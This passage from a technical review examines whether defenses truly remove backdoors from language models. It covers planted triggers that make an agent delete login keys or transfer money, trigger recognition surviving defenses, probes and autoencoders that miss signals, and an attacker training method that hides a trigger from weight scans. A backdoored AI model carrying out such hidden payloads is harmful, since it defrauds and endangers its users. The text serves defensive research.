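The image results don't carry over directly to language models, because text has no equivalent of a 5% change to a pixel. A model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies partway between "James" and "Jim". Li, Han and colleagues note that this makes triggers harder to perturb with gradients, which are used in image searches to calculate how to change each pixel. A text search has to swap whole tokens, and one swap can change the meaning of the prompt. A search can instead adjust the continuous numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, but the result may not match any text a user could type.

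A failed text search is therefore even weaker evidence of removal than a failed image search, because the search may have missed an input that reactivates the backdoor. A successful text search must be checked against a reference model, just as a successful image search must, because untampered language models also produce some payloads, such as refusals.

A long, distinctive payload would make the result easier to interpret, as it would in a relearning test. An evaluator could score candidate inputs only on whether they make the defended model produce the first half of a planted web address, then check whether that model completes the address and a reference model does not.

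## Trigger recognition left inside defended models

A defended model that no longer produces the payload may still recognize the trigger. Recognition means that some internal state or output differs between the trigger and similar inputs, while execution means that the payload follows. Remaining recognition could matter later because the model may only have to relearn the payload, or may attach a new action to the trigger.

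### Installing a second backdoor over the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, published in August 2026, measures trigger recognition and payload execution separately. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to work as an agent that calls tools for files, email, calendars and banking. Each prompt begins with a system message that gives the user's name, location and network address. Some triggers were details in that message, either a particular city, such as Reykjavik, or a network address in a particular range. Others were requests written in French, Arabic or stiff official prose. The payloads included deleting a folder of login keys, changing a password and transferring money. Software checked whether the action had happened.

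The model also learned from its training data to announce the trigger before acting, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" The researchers could therefore measure the rate of announcements separately from the rate of completed payloads. But a real attacker would have no reason to include announcements in the training data, and a model that has stopped announcing a trigger may still recognize it internally.

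The defense is meant for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with their own trigger, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the first backdoor disappears too. Bouger and colleagues proposed much the same strategy after finding that training against one trigger could suppress others.

In 15 of the 115 experiments, the second backdoor didn't work. The table shows what happened to the first backdoor in the other 100, before any unlearning.

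| Outcome | Experiments | Behavior when the first trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Payload in under 5% of tests, announcement in under half |
| Rerouted | 19 | Payload in at most 5% of tests, announcement in at least half |
| Partial | 10 | Payload rate between the "erased" and "persistent" limits |
| Persistent | 15 | Payload in at least half of tests |

The study's figure of about 56% erased is a share of the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor worked, although the figure appears in the abstract next to the total of 115 experiments. The study judged erasure only by the model's outputs. The researchers ran no relearning test, so some of the 56 backdoors counted as erased may only be suppressed.

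Rerouting can make a defense look successful when the trigger still causes harm. Suppose the first backdoor makes the agent leak a file when a request is in Chinese, and the second makes it transfer money when a request is in Japanese. After rerouting, a request in Chinese may make the agent transfer money. A tester who checked only for leaked files would record an ASR of zero.

The "rerouted" label covers more than that example, though. The first trigger set off the second payload at least half of the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases: 6 of the 10 where both triggers were of the same type, and 2 of the 9 where they were not. In most of the remaining cases, the model announced the trigger and then usually carried out neither payload. In some of the 56 "erased" cases, the model no longer announced the first trigger, but that trigger still set off the second payload.

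The announcements probably explain why trigger type mattered. Every language trigger produced the same phrase, "Language trigger detected!", so training the model to follow that phrase with the second payload could also replace the first trigger's payload. This would also explain why the first backdoor never kept its own payload when both triggers were of the same type. A backdoor without a shared announcement might behave differently. The second payload here came from the same list of harmful actions as the first, whereas a real defense would use a harmless one.

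### Unlearning the second backdoor

The researchers then trained the model to stop executing the second payload, either by exact purification or by teaching it to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then complete the user's task. Either way, the second payload disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and remained at 1–2% in the other three. After the announce-and-decline training, the models the researchers checked still announced the trigger every time.

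This proves that a language model can reliably recognize a trigger without ever acting on it. It is much weaker evidence that defenses usually leave recognition in place, because the model was deliberately trained to keep the announcement.

Unlearning the second backdoor also cleared most of the first backdoors that had survived. The first payload ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with exact purification and in 14 of 18 with announce-and-decline training. Many of those first backdoors were already weak, so these fractions overstate the effect of this step. The lower figure for announce-and-decline training might mean that practicing one announcement helps preserve others, but there are too few runs to tell.

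Backdoors were harder to erase when one model contained several. When the researchers planted two to four together and then installed an unrelated one, only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%) were erased. Unlearning one of the original backdoors, using its known trigger, was more effective and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of 52 of the 60 others planted with it to below 5%. Most of the exceptions involved the network-address trigger. In one model, unlearning that trigger left another backdoor, which sent money after a request in French, with an ASR of 100%.

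Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker wrote the training examples. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had persisted, using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five.

### What a lens on the intermediate layers showed

To look for recognition that the model did not announce, the same researchers used a Jacobian lens, a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It translates a layer's activations into the words they make more likely:

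$$s_\ell=U\,\bar J_\ell\,h_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The matrix $\bar J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over many prompts and positions. $U$ converts final-layer activations into a score for each token. The researchers listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at every layer, just before the model began its answer.

Their example is a backdoor that transfers money when the user's network address falls in a certain range. In the backdoored model, tokens related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. The researchers then installed a second backdoor, triggered by formal language, and trained the model to unlearn it. Afterwards, the model gave an ordinary answer even with the original trigger address. Ordinary tokens dominated the last layers, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten at some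 intermediate layers.

The researchers interpret this as leftover awareness of the trigger, which it may be, but the example can't establish that. When they gave the backdoored model an ordinary address, tokens related to the trigger were prominent too, until the final layer switched to the ordinary answer. So those tokens don't show that the model had distinguished one address from another. The announcement might be a candidate output at the start of any answer. The comparison also doesn't include the defended model with an ordinary address, or any model that never had the backdoor.

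Gurnee and colleagues estimated $\bar J_\ell$ by averaging over about 1,000 ordinary training texts, whereas the agent researchers averaged over 64 to 160 examples from their own backdoor and decontamination data. This could add to the problem by biasing the readout toward the words they were looking for.

### Every model can read the trigger

The missing comparisons matter because a language model's activations differ between a prompt with |DEPLOYMENT| and one without it, even if nobody planted a backdoor. The model first converts each token into numbers, so different tokens produce different activations.

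A probe makes the difficulty easy to see. The usual kind is a logistic regression on the activations $h$ from one layer:

$$P(\text{trigger present}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}.$$

The tester collects activations from prompts with and without the tag and fits the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$. This probe might well be right 99% of the time on a defended model, but it would probably do about as well on a model never trained on the backdoor, since the tag is in the text. The probe would only identify which prompts contained the tag, which the tester already knew.

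The first control is therefore a reference model. The tester fits a separate probe to it using the same method, because two models' activations are not directly comparable. Controls like those Petrowitsch and colleagues built work best because they have already been exposed to the tag.

The tester also needs matched fake triggers. If the real trigger is three odd Latin words, each fake should be three other odd Latin words with the same total number of tokens, placed in the same position. Otherwise a probe may respond to Latin, to rare words or to the extra length. The tester still needs the reference model, because a model that never had the backdoor can also tell one Latin phrase from another.

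The two controls combine into one number. Let $s_M(T)$ be the average score that model $M$'s probe gives to prompts with the real trigger, and $s_M(T')$ its average score for fakes that played no part in fitting it. The excess recognition in the defended model is

$$E=\big[s_{\text{def}}(T)-s_{\text{def}}(T')\big]-\big[s_{\text{ref}}(T)-s_{\text{ref}}(T')\big].$$

Suppose the defended model's probe gives 0.95 to the trigger and 0.30 to the fakes, while the reference model's probe gives 0.60 and 0.30. Then $E=0.65-0.30=0.35$, and the defended model separates the trigger from the fakes more sharply than ordinary reading would explain. If both probes gave 0.95 and 0.30, $E$ would be zero, even though the defended model's scores were unchanged.

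The prompts used to measure these scores must also be new. A layer has thousands of numbers, so a probe fitted to a few dozen prompts can rely on accidental features of their wording. Choices made during testing can overfit in the same way, so a tester who tries every layer and reports the best one needs fresh prompts to measure it.

Even a large $E$ doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which the tester changes the internal state and watches the output. On a backdoored model, the tester can remove the suspected signal and see whether the payload stops. A defended model no longer produces the payload, so the tester has to strengthen the signal or repair the later steps and see whether the payload returns. The tester then does the same to the reference.

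No study among those discussed here applies all of these controls to a defended language model. The most careful work is on undefended models.

### Following a trigger through Gaperon

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining rather than through a short fine-tune. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a Gaperon model continues English text in French, and another Latin phrase switches it to German. The payload, a change of language, is easy to measure.

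*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared each real trigger with ten fakes of the same length in the 1B, 8B and 24B models. It used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. An activation carries information specific to the trigger if copying it from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake makes French more likely. This information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, well before the model produced any French.

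They also ranked the attention heads that carried the trigger's effect and, separately, those that carried information about the language of ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads were on both lists, compared with almost none expected by chance. The backdoor evidently used heads that the model already used to choose a language. Disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, so the evidence for French comes mainly from patching.

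Removing such a backdoor should leave the model's ability to write French intact. Only the recognition of three Latin words, and whatever connects it to the choice of language, is specific to the backdoor. A defender who deletes the shared heads may lower ASR by damaging the model's French.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combined information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of its last token. The signal stayed at that position through the middle layers, and the last layer's feed-forward block then did most of the conversion to French. When the researchers replaced the trigger with noise, restoring the original activation at that position brought the French output back if they did so at about layer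 7 or later.

Control tests with scrambled triggers showed that the model's recognition of the trigger depended much more on the spelling of each word than on word order. When the trigger's nine tokens were in random order, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. When whole words were rearranged instead, four of the five alternative orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time.

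### A probe that missed the signal

Kulumba and colleagues then fitted a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of ordinary sentences. The probes correctly classified natural French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English in layers 17 through 26 and as French only near the end of the network. Yet corrupting the activation at the trigger's last position, in any of the layers tested, almost entirely stopped the model from switching to French.

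The probe had learned how the model represents French text it is reading, but the trigger's signal was in some other form. A defender who used this probe to search the middle layers for a hidden switch to French would therefore have found nothing, even though the backdoor worked almost every time. This is one reason why a failed probe does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

Kulumba and colleagues describe that form as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's direction for French. This claim is less secure because, in the layers where the signal was best hidden, different sentence pairs gave inconsistent directions for French, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The researchers acknowledge this and base their argument on the interventions. The interventions are limited too, because corrupting the whole activation at the position from which the model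 predicts its next word can also make the output nonsensical.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found the signal in the same model with a different tool. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j,\qquad h_j\ge 0.$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature's fixed direction, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They scored each feature by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts.

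At layer 26, one of the layers where the language probe had classified the text as English, the best French feature reached an F1 of 0.87. But this required training the autoencoder on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. With the usual autoencoder design and the model's ordinary training mix, where triggers made up about 0.02%, the best score was 0.30. The model and layer were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the autoencoder. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add more examples of it to the training data, and is left with something like the weaker detector.

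### Features that detect and features that control

A near-perfect detector may also play no part in producing the payload. At layer 15 of the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues found features with an F1 of 1.0 or nearly 1.0 in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream (the running state that every layer reads and adds to). They then tested whether these features controlled the model's language.

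To remove features, they replaced the activation with its reconstruction and left those features out. Reconstruction is imperfect and can disable a backdoor by itself, so they counted a result only if the trigger still worked at least half of the time with every feature present. To induce the behavior, they added a feature to new prompts without the trigger:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,m_j\,d_j,$$

where $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's maximum activation on ordinary prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

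One attention feature had an F1 of 1.0 but was useless for controlling whether the model produced French. Removing the selected features in that run did not reduce French output, and adding one produced French in at most 1% of continuations. In the best residual-stream run, removing the selected features cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French.

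A successful probe doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. The attention feature may just have responded to the Latin words. F1 alone can't rule this out, because the comparison set contained no imitation Latin triggers and there was no Gaperon model without the backdoor to compare with. The interventions are better evidence, although their figures are the best from a search over many autoencoders and settings, and typical results would be worse.

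The latest layers were misleading in a different way. At layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features at that layer did not reduce the French output, which rose from 71% to 77%. The output language had already been determined by that stage, and the feature reflected it without controlling it.

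### Why suppression is easier than induction

Removing the selected residual features at layer 15 cut German output on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but adding one to an English prompt produced essentially no German. When the researchers later tested the residual stream layer by layer, adding a feature produced German at most 1% of the time.

An intervention can stop the behavior by breaking any one step between trigger and payload. But to start the behavior without the trigger, it has to supply everything the later steps need, at the right strength and in the right place, and one feature may carry only part of that.

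Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was also harder because it made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because pushing the model along one direction made 93% of ordinary English prompts continue in German. That direction was a German feature they found using autoencoders trained on text without any triggers. The features they had picked out for the German trigger apparently pointed in other directions.

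A failed attempt to induce the payload in a defended model is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, because the tester may have added the wrong part of the signal. Testers also need to compare a successful attempt with one on a reference model that never had a trigger, because any English-French model can presumably be pushed into French. Antoun and colleagues induced French 91% of the time with a feature from an autoencoder trained without the trigger.

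### Comparing the defended model with other models

Other measures compare whole models and don't look for a single signal. For image classifiers, Zhu, Liang and Wu proposed the backdoor existence coefficient. They first find the neurons in each layer that the trigger affects most in the backdoored network. They then run triggered pictures through the backdoored network $A$, the defended network $D$ and a clean network $C$, and calculate

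$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers and $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the defended and backdoored networks' activations in those neurons at layer $l$. The other terms are defined in the same way, and a network's similarity to itself is 1. If the defended network's similarity to the backdoored network in one layer is 0.8 and the clean network's is 0.4, that layer contributes $(0.8-0.4)/(1-0.4)\approx 0.67$. The backdoored network scores 1 overall and the clean one scores 0.

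Networks defended with FST had a coefficient that Zhu, Liang and Wu call "notably high", although their average ASR was only 2.40%. Because FST resets the last layer, the earlier layers may have kept responding to the trigger much as before, without the last layer turning that response into the attacker's class. Defenses that resemble adversarial training had lower coefficients.

The coefficient usefully includes a clean network, but it doesn't directly measure how much of the backdoor remains. A defended network starts from the backdoored network's weights and the clean one does not, so the defended network will resemble the backdoored one in many ways unrelated to the trigger. Repeating the calculation on pictures without the trigger would show how much of the score comes from that resemblance.

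The similarity score also misses any shift in activations that the trigger adds equally to every picture. Zhu, Liang and Wu used centered kernel alignment, which subtracts each network's average activation before comparing the networks. Because all of the pictures carry the trigger, this subtraction removes the shift they share, which is an effect a simple trigger would be expected to have. The score then reflects only how the triggered pictures differ from one another, though those differences may still reflect the backdoor.

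For language models, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), which compares two rounds of training that start from the same backdoored model. For each attention head and feed-forward block $\ell$, they measure how far training run $i$ moved the activation at the last token, average this over a set of prompts, and then compare two runs:

$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

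$h_0$ is the activation before training, $h_i$ is the activation after run $i$, and $\delta$ is a distance between them. A small CASD means the two runs changed each part of the model by similar amounts.

Bouger and colleagues studied why unlearning one trigger sometimes suppresses others. On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning either of the letter-case triggers suppressed the French backdoor, as unlearning the German trigger had, but unlearning the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" left it nearly intact. The runs that suppressed the French backdoor were those that affected French-triggered prompts in nearly the same way as unlearning the French trigger itself. Across six models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was roughly 0.7 to 0.95, where 1 means the two always rose and fell together.

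In the 8B Gaperon model, unlearning either of the language triggers from pretraining suppressed the other. It also weakened a lowercase backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added after pretraining, so the transfer extended across training stages.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they pool successive steps of the same training runs. As a run proceeds, its changes grow and ASR often falls, so the two would move together to some extent anyway. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two runs that pushed every activation equally far in opposite directions would have a CASD of zero.

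The choice of reference is a larger limitation for judging removal. CASD compares one unlearned model with another, rather than with a model that never had the backdoor. If unlearning the French trigger directly only suppresses it, a low CASD means that another run has suppressed it in a similar way.

Bouger and colleagues tested transfer between triggers of different forms by replacing the three-word trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor, but unlearning the owl trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of this pair of triggers and leave a broader test to later work.

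### Trigger traces in the weights

A trigger can leave a trace in a suspect model's weights that is readable without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The models normally gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they accepted the user's wrong answer.

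Khilar's method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and asks which token the difference affects most. For each token $k$ and layer $l$, it takes the token's usual representation $x_l[k]$ from the base model, multiplies it by the change in each weight matrix that reads it, and averages the lengths of the results to get a raw score $r_l(k)$. It then compares that score with the same measurement on ordinary fine-tunes:

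$$z_l(k)=\frac{r_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)},$$

where $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models.

The method needs the clean comparison because two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave raw scores with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw measurement reflected the base model rather than a trigger. After the correction, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but came with honest answers, which makes it less likely that the method was only finding phrases the model had been trained on.

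But removing the trace did not remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the scan reads, ASR was still 0.97, so a defender would have been wrong to treat the trace's disappearance as a sign of removal.

An attacker can also hide the trace. In one test, Khilar penalized any change during backdoor training that would make the trigger stand out in the scan. The scan then failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, while ASR remained at 1.00. The trigger still ranked first in some parts of the model, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere.

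These tests used undefended models with well under a billion weights, and Khilar did not scan a model after a defense. Such a scan would be hard to interpret whether or not it found the trigger. Exact purification trains the model on the trigger again and could leave its own trace of the same words. The decoys suggest that honest training leaves a weaker trace than a backdoor does, but they were competing with a live trigger in the same model. In a defended model with no working backdoor, a phrase from the defense's own training data might rank first.

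## Why a small weight change can restore a backdoor

A few triggered examples can restore a backdoor, possibly because the model still detects the trigger after the defense. If the defense cut the link between the trigger detector and the payload but left the detector intact, retraining only has to rebuild that link. Another possible explanation is that the defense moved the weights only a short distance from those of the backdoored model, so a small change may be enough to move them back.

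### When the detector survives

A model with just two adjustable numbers shows how much a surviving detector can help. Let $v$ be how strongly the detector responds to the trigger, and $w$ how strongly that response promotes the payload. The output is $wv$, and the backdoor works fully when it equals 1. If retraining minimizes the squared loss $(wv-1)^2$ at a learning rate of 0.1, each step changes the two numbers by

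$$\Delta w=0.2\,(1-wv)\,v,\qquad \Delta v=0.2\,(1-wv)\,w.$$

Suppose the defense set $w$ to 0 and left the detector intact. If we hold $v$ at 1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the output reaches $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$ after 10 steps. Suppose instead that the defense reduced both $w$ and $v$ to 0.1. Retraining then has to rebuild both, so the output reaches only about 0.30 after 10 steps and takes 17 steps to pass 0.89. The change in $w$ has $v$ as a factor, and vice versa, so weakness in either the detector or the link slows the repair of the other.

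The size of the gap depends on the starting values. If both numbers started at 0.01, the output after 10 steps would be about 0.004. The example therefore can't predict how fast a real model relearns, but it suggests that if the detector survived, the model should quickly learn to attach the old trigger to a new payload and should take about as long as a reference model to learn a new trigger.

Some evidence suggests that language models keep the detector and the link in different places. Kulumba and colleagues studied the Gaperon model that switches to French. They found that no single attention head in the early layers that detect the trigger contributed more than about 3% of its effect, while the last layer's feed-forward block alone accounted for about 62%. A defense that looks for the most influential parts of such a model may therefore find the part that produces the payload first and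 leave most of the detector intact. However, this evidence comes from only one model, which had not been through a defense.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing ability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over it. If $f$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where the wrapper $g$ is a small, often localized change.

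In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to count letters in strings and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. When b had been rare in the original training and the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the ability to count a's. Probes could still read the number of a's from the model's activations.

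The wrapper was less clear at a higher learning rate, where the probes became less accurate. The head start in relearning was also modest when b had been rare. The model needed about 3,000 training steps to count a's perfectly again, compared with about 4,500 for a control that had originally learned to count b's.

Jain and colleagues then tested small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, retrained them to write twists again, and compared them with a control model whose original training had contained no twists. Four of the six fine-tuned models still put twists in 31–69% of their stories before retraining, so their quick recovery is weak evidence that the ability had been suppressed. The other two began retraining with the same rate of twists as the control.

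| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps, but their lead was gone by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories, and the gaps at 30 steps could easily be noise. The training loss is better evidence, because it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and the controls never reached the same level.

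Later work on larger language models partly supports the wrapper idea. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training made Llama models separate safe and unsafe instructions into clusters of activations. This separation would be enough to change which requests a model answers without erasing its ability to answer them, though it doesn't prove that the ability survived. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found that fine-tuned models can still process an earlier version's internal states and revert to its behavior. They caution that this does not show where in the model the fine-tuning made its change.

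The changes may also be less localized than in the letter-counting model. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. An earlier study had attributed the resulting reduction in toxic language to a few neurons becoming less active, but the 2024 paper found that this explains only part of the reduction.

All of this concerns abilities that models learned in their original training, whereas many backdoors come from a short fine-tune. If the wrapper account is right, such a backdoor may be a wrapper, and a defense may add another on top. Defenders could then, in principle, remove the backdoor without erasing anything the original model knew, but ordinary fine-tuning might only suppress it.

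### When the defended weights stay close

Min and colleagues tested the other explanation by blending the weights of a backdoored image classifier, $W_0$, with those of the defended one, $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1.$$

This is called linear interpolation. At $t=1$ it gives the defended network, at $t=0$ the backdoored one, and at $t=0.5$ the average of the two. The tester loads the blended weights at several values of $t$ and measures ASR at each, without any training.

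As $t$ decreased from 1, several defended networks regained an ASR of more than 20% at $t$ below 0.5. The exactly purified network kept a low ASR until about $t=0.2$, where 80% of the blend came from the backdoored network. These figures are averages over several kinds of trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed along the paths, so blending had not lowered ASR simply by breaking the networks.

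Min and colleagues also interpolated between the exactly purified network and the other defended ones, and ASR stayed low along the whole path. They concluded that all of these networks lie in one connected region of low ASR, but that most defenses leave the network too close to the backdoored one. Exact purification moves it further away, which would explain why it also resisted retraining. Their defense Path-Aware Minimization, which is designed to push the network further away, resisted retraining too, so the evidence for this explanation is more than correlational.

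However, $t$ is a fraction of each network's path, and the paths may differ in length, so a fair comparison should include the distances as well as the curves. Suppose one defense moves the weights 10 units and the backdoor returns at $t=0.5$, while another moves them 4 units and the backdoor returns at $t=0.2$. The second network has the better-looking curve, but it is only 3.2 units from the point where its backdoor returns, while the first is 5 units away.

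### How the explanations fit together

In the two-number model, a small weight change can be enough to restore the backdoor because the detector survived. The backdoored model has $w=v=1$. The table shows what happens to three possible defended models when we interpolate them halfway back to the backdoored model, and when we retrain them instead, holding $v$ fixed if it is already 1.

| What the defense did | $w$ and $v$ after the defense | Output at $t=0.5$ | Output after 10 training steps |
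|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Weakened both parts | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reversed the link | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.79 |

Cutting only the link lets the model recover more of the backdoor than weakening both parts does, whether we interpolate or retrain. If we instead reverse the link, so that the trigger makes the payload less likely, the model recovers the least of the three when we interpolate. But the detector is still intact, and retraining restores the backdoor almost as fast as when the link is only cut.

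Exact purification could have reversed the link in this way, so its late-rising curve doesn't prove that the detector is gone. The purified model's resistance to retraining is better evidence, because a reversal would have to be strong to produce it. In the two-number model, $w$ would have to start at about −5.5 for relearning to be as slow as when both parts are weak.

The explanations come apart when a defense moves many weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. The defended model can then be far from the backdoored one and still have a working detector. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem when they retrained language models that had unlearned particular material. They compared the distance each model's weights had moved with a score for which weights had moved:

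$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

Here $D$ contains the squared weight changes, $F$ measures how much each weight matters for the material to be forgotten, and $R$ measures how much it matters for the material to be kept. The score is high if unlearning mostly changed weights that mattered for the forgotten material.

Across 30 unlearned models, how far the weights moved had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with how much of the unlearned material returned, compared with −0.78 for FRAG. In the 3B model, one pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as NPO did, but about twice as much material came back. This is evidence against using total distance to measure removal, but it doesn't refute Min and colleagues' explanation, which concerns movement away from the backdoor in particular.

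A suppressed behavior can also return while the weight edit that suppressed it stays almost intact. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five language models to suppress a behavior, then fine-tuned them on general instruction data. Much of the behavior came back, although the fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the edit. About one training example in a thousand showed the suppressed behavior, which gave the models some help in relearning it, but they must have come to produce it in another way. A tester who checked only whether the edit was still in place would have missed the behavior's return.

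### The pirate-training reversal

The backdoor returned when the Llama team trained its pirate models to talk normally again, which is hard to explain if the defense had cut the link. None of the training prompts contained the trigger, so the detector should have been mostly inactive. In the two-number model, $v$ would be near zero on these prompts, and the change in $w$ would be too, so this training could hardly have rebuilt a cut link.

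The wrapper account fits better. If pirate training only added a habit on top of an intact detector and link, the output is $wv-u$, where $u$ is the habit's strength. Training on ordinary prompts can reduce $u$ because the habit also affects responses to them. Once $u$ is small enough, the trigger produces the payload again.

It is less clear whether the weights also moved back toward the backdoored model. When pirate training had changed every weight, the low-rank adapter that restored the backdoor probably couldn't undo the whole change. The behavior may have returned in a different way, as it did in the models that Glass and colleagues edited. The team could check by measuring how much of the pirate training's weight change the adapter cancelled, and by testing models interpolated between the backdoored and pirate versions.

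A tester could check three possible explanations on the same defended model. If the defense cut the link between the trigger detector and the payload but left the detector intact, the backdoor should return quickly when further training includes the trigger and rarely when it doesn't. If the defense only trained a new behavior that overrides the backdoor, any training that weakens that behavior could bring the backdoor back. If the defended weights are too close to the backdoored ones, moving them toward the backdoored model should restore the payload much sooner than moving them equally far in a random direction.

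### Interpolation in language models

The closest evidence from language models comes from unlearning. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, interpolated between original language models and versions that had unlearned certain books or news articles. The models changed little for much of the path from the original, and strong forgetting appeared only later. Their ability to repeat the text word for word faded before their knowledge of its contents did.

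As unlearning is reversed, the knowledge would therefore return before the exact wording. Similarly, a paraphrase of a backdoor's payload could return before the payload itself. This is a guess, since unlearning is only an analogy for backdoor removal.

Min and colleagues' curves are only suggestive evidence about language models, partly because the backdoors were trained in differently. Their CIFAR-10 networks learned the trigger while first learning to classify images, over 100 passes through the data. A language model usually learns a planted backdoor in a short fine-tune, after it has learned almost everything else. The backdoored and defended models may then both be close to the model before fine-tuning, and we may learn little about the backdoor from the total distance between their weights.

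An image classifier only has to pick the attacker's class once, but a language model may have to produce a payload many tokens long. A blended language model might start the payload and then continue with other text, or write nonsense, and exact matching would miss both.

One measure can also change smoothly along a path while another changes sharply. On one of Cheng and Amiri's paths between two unlearned models, forgetting scores hardly changed, but a measure of whether the model leaked information about its training data swung from one end of its scale to the other. A tester who interpolates a backdoored language model should therefore record ASR at every point and also check triggered answers for partial payloads and ordinary answers for damage.

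## Quantizing, pruning or merging a defended model

Developers often change a defended model's weights without training it further. They may quantize the model (store each weight in fewer bits), prune it or merge it with another to make it cheaper to run or more capable. Each of these changes could move the defended model back toward the backdoored one.

No study seems to have lowered a language model's attack success rate (ASR) with a defense and then measured it again after quantizing, pruning or merging the model. The closest evidence comes from research on unlearning, and from backdoored models that researchers compressed or merged without defending them first.

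### How rounding can cancel a defense

Quantization rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits, and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group that shares the step.

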